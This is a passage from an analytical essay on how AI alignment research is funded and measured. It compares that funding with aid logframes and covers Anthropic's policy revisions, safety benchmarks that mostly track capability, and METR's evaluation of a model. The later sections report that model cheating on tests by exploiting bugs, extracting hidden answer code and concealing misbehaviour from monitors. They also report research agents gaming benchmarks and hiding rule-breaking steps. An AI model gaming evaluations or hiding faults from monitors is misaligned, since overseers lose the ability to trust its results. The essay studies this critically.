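Chen and colleagues picked these faults partly because public tests for them already existed. They contrast these faults with problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, where nobody can easily check an answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents working on such problems would make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and that developers would wrongly believe their models were safe. Methods have therefore become cheaper for faults that people can already measure, but the experiment gives no reason to think the other problems have become easier.

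### A plan updated or a commitment weakened

The foundation's other assumption depended on promises like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under this voluntary policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards if a model became capable of, for example, helping someone make biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptably low.

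Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but doesn't treat them as hard commitments.

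Anthropic (2026) explained the change by assessing its own theory of change, which few of CGIAR's programmes had managed to do. It judged that the policy had pushed its staff to build stronger safeguards, including filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months, although the timing doesn't prove they followed Anthropic's example.

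Other parts of the theory had failed. Anthropic had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a danger threshold, and had hoped to use such moments to persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could then no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get more evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

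On one reading, Anthropic updated a plan. It named the assumptions that had failed and gave its reasons, as the nurse project's manager should do if she wants to switch to auxiliary midwives. It also thought one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic could have kept the old policy by defining those safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but decided this would go against the policy's spirit. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow.

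On the other reading, Anthropic weakened a commitment. A promise to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, because that is when a company has the strongest reason to carry on, so the promise is worth much less if it lapses then. Governments' slowness is also an odd reason to withdraw it, since that makes companies' own restraint more important. Anthropic both requested and approved the change, whereas the nurse project's manager has to convince her funder. GovAI worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

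Each reading is right about a different part of the policy. Anthropic had good reasons to revise its plan for which safeguards to use at each level of capability, but it also weakened its commitment to pause. Like an aid agency's logframe, the policy contained both a plan and a commitment, so revising the plan gave Anthropic an occasion to change the commitment too.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0. The policy is closer to the opposite of a lock-frame, because a company that can rewrite its policy several times a year isn't bound by it very tightly.

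### Redrawing the map

Suppose the foundation now thinks that someone is almost certain to find a working method, but lowers its estimate of the chance of adoption to 40% because a company has weakened its promise. The overall chance is still about 40%, but the best use of the next grant has changed.

| | 2024 map | 2026 map |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one method works | 78% | About 100% |
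| Chance that a developer adopts it | 50% | 40% |
| Overall chance | 39% | About 40% |
| Gain from funding one more team | 4 points | Almost none |
| Gain from raising the chance of adoption by 10 points | 8 points | 10 points |

A foundation that kept the 2024 map would keep funding more methods. The lower figure for adoption is only a guess. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, so developers may have become more willing to act on safety problems for other reasons. But the foundation can't correct its guess until it notices that conditions have changed. If its map had included the dated assumption "in March 2026, Anthropic's policy still rules out releasing a model without adequate safeguards", someone could have checked it in a few minutes.

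Nobody seems to have recorded a case of alignment researchers sticking to an outdated plan because a funder required it, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly abandoned a plan that wasn't working. The concern about frozen plans therefore rests on reasoning, mostly about timing. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered grants for single projects lasting six months to two years. A two-year grant that began in the summer of 2025 would still have a year to run after both assumptions had changed.

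### Safety benchmarks as targets

Researchers usually show that a method works by raising a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure safety or mostly general capability. If scores rise whenever a company builds a bigger model, the company can present gains in general capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

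They collected 26 chat models' scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to combine them into a single capability score for each model. This score captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were in the same order, and −100% that they were in reverse order.

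| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Not falling back on stereotypes | −37% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
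| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because a more capable model may really repeat fewer misconceptions. But the correlation makes credit hard to assign, as national statistics did for the Jamaican project that aimed to reduce unemployment. Suppose a company's new model scores 75 on a truthfulness test and its old one scored 60. If the new model would have scored 72 without the safety team's work, the team contributed 3 of the 15 points gained. Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers may do more good by working on faults that won't go away as models get larger.

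The correlations describe models from 2024 or earlier, and some may have changed since. Later studies found other problems. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for risks already identified. They also found that 79% relied mainly on pass rates, which don't account for how serious a failure is or how often it would arise in use. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. When Yu and colleagues allowed for how often people make such requests, the model's estimated exposure to hateful content was about seven times higher.

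Sometimes a benchmark doesn't measure what its name suggests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to test the same quality often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Developers often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a model. Ren and colleagues had already found that one part of BBQ mostly measured capability, and that Google DeepMind had reported it as a safety result.

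A scoring rule can also reward a model that isn't making any judgement. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether each was unsafe. The headline score combines the share of unsafe records it catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives a score of

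2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69.

That beats five of the 21 models tested in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026). The paper also studied AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives models higher safety scores for completing less of a harmful task. A model can therefore score well because it refuses or because it can't finish the task. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first of 18 on AgentHarm but last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge.

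It isn't clear how much these scores affect what companies release. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. Most worked in industry, and they said their safety evaluations relied on internal tests, users' feedback and logs rather than published benchmarks. They often didn't know whether anyone was using the benchmarks they had built. Five people recruited partly through the interviewers' contacts can't represent the field. But if their experience is common, a flawed public benchmark does more to mislead researchers and readers than to cause a bad release.

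The large share of benchmarks that test for familiar risks shows that researchers prefer to study what they can measure, as do the reasons Chen and colleagues give for choosing their ten faults. Their choice was reasonable for a first experiment. Nobody has shown that this preference has pulled effort away from more important work, but cheap agents could tilt research further toward what is measurable, because they can raise any score that a computer can check.

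### Gaming by the model

When clinic staff exaggerate how many children they have vaccinated, an outside survey can correct the figure, and the children can't fake immunity to help the clinic. An AI model, however, can change its behaviour when it recognises a test, or find a way to pass without doing the task.

METR, a research organisation that tests leading models, had this problem when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half of the time. In some runs the model exploited a bug in the test or used a method that the task forbids, both of which METR counts as cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

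| How METR treated runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule matters so much because the estimate depends on where the success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the testers exclude the four cheating runs, the rate is three out of six, or 50%.

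Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest of three estimates puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR didn't consider any of the estimates robust. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. It also thought the wording of the instructions could affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

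METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see. OpenAI's monitoring had also caught the model concealing misbehaviour, which suggested the monitoring would catch something worse. METR would be more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to hide them.

A drop in reported misbehavior can mean that a company has made its model safer or that its monitors are missing more. Suppose one model misbehaves 100 times and the monitors catch 80% of the cases, so the company reports 80. It reports 32 for the next model. That model may have misbehaved only 40 times, with the monitors still catching 80%. Or it may have misbehaved 100 times and hidden it so well that the monitors caught only 32%. METR says an evaluation before release can't settle which is true, because outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

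AI agents that do alignment research can also game their targets. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating, a figure that leaves out any cheating they missed. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others wrote training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a step that broke the rules.

The experiment also included useful defences. The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks, and their score was the geometric mean of the gains, which falls to zero if any one benchmark shows no gain. If a method closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is 0%. Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden and used open-ended conversations as a final check. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the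 improvement didn't carry over to other tests. DFID's health programme in Pakistan had a similar problem because it used the same indicators to pay charities and to judge them.

Gaming by models and research agents is therefore documented, but the evidence about human researchers is weaker. Ren and colleagues suggest that some researchers may describe capabilities work as safety research to win grants. They offer this as an explanation and didn't measure it.

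### What funders ask researchers to report

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has reporting rules that would be familiar to an aid worker. It runs the Alignment Project, which had £27 million in funding when *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced its first 60 projects. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI pays grant holders monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. Under AISI's example contract, the institute also reviews each grant every month.

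AISI told applicants that it had originally planned to pay when a project finished, but switched to monthly payments after feedback, to help smaller organisations with their cash flow. If each monthly report takes a day, a team spends 12 days a year on reports, or about 5% of one person's working time. This is far less than the eight months a year that a USAID mission director described.

A milestone could still keep a team on the wrong work. Suppose a team promised in January 2026 to deliver a new method against deception by December. In August it learns that AI agents can find such methods in hours, and decides that a harder test of deception would be more useful. If its next payment depends on the method, it may finish it anyway. An adviser who understands the research could agree to a new milestone in one conversation. AISI does assign a research sponsor to work with shortlisted applicants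 on their proposals.

In the first stage of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, applicants sent 300 words and the funder aimed to reply within two weeks. It then asked promising applicants for more about their plans, timeline and budget, and might ask how a proposal related to the dangers that most concerned it. That is close to asking for a theory of change, but without a standard form.

The funder's choice of topics probably has more influence than its paperwork. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, starred its favourites, and warned that it would set a high bar for three of the areas: designing more transparent models, thinking more clearly about the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Results in the last two would be hard to measure, but the funder didn't give this as its reason for the high bar, and it set no special bar for theoretical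 work on how models generalise. It acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew.

The demand for reports is documented, at least at AISI, but the claim that it causes harm is unsupported. There seems to be no study of whether reporting changes what alignment researchers do, and no public account of what training programmes ask their participants to report. A funder could find out whether reporting affects research by comparing teams' proposals with the work they did and asking the teams why they did or didn't change course.

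### How alignment funding differs from aid

No funder has required all alignment research to use a single matrix, as donors did in aid. Teams can leave their causal chains vague, but they can also revise them without asking permission. Private funders also have no equivalent of the congressional committees and auditors who supervised USAID, so they have less reason to demand figures for reports to an overseer. AISI is a government body and has more of this kind of oversight.

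Lighter oversight also means fewer independent checks. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any risk conclusions based on private information. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. By contrast, the surveys that exposed Gavi's inflated vaccination figures didn't need approval from the governments that had reported those figures.

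Funders of alignment research often understand it well. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement from a programme that trains new researchers, invites fellows to help investigate grants for a team that gave out more than $150 million in 2025. Honig's work suggests that informed judgment is most useful where conditions change quickly and results are hard to verify, and both are true of alignment research. But Open Philanthropy acknowledged that experts can favour the approaches they already know.

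Some likely users of the research help pay for it. According to AISI, the Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. This is like the health ministry in the nurse project paying for part of the training, which would give it a reason to hire the nurses. Companies might also steer research towards problems they want solved, but no one has recorded a case of this in the Alignment Project.

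In aid, a count of the final result can eventually correct misleading figures from earlier in the chain. If the nurse project reports thousands of attended births but as many women die as before, the district's death register will show that something is wrong. Researchers can also count some harms from AI, such as data lost through mistakes that a model concealed, but they can't count a catastrophe that they hope will never happen.

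Suppose a new method cuts the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of getting through ten years safely would rise from about 82% (0.98¹⁰) to about 90% (0.99¹⁰). Ten safe years would therefore be almost as likely if the method failed as if it worked, so funders would still have to judge it mainly by whether developers use it and how models behave in tests.
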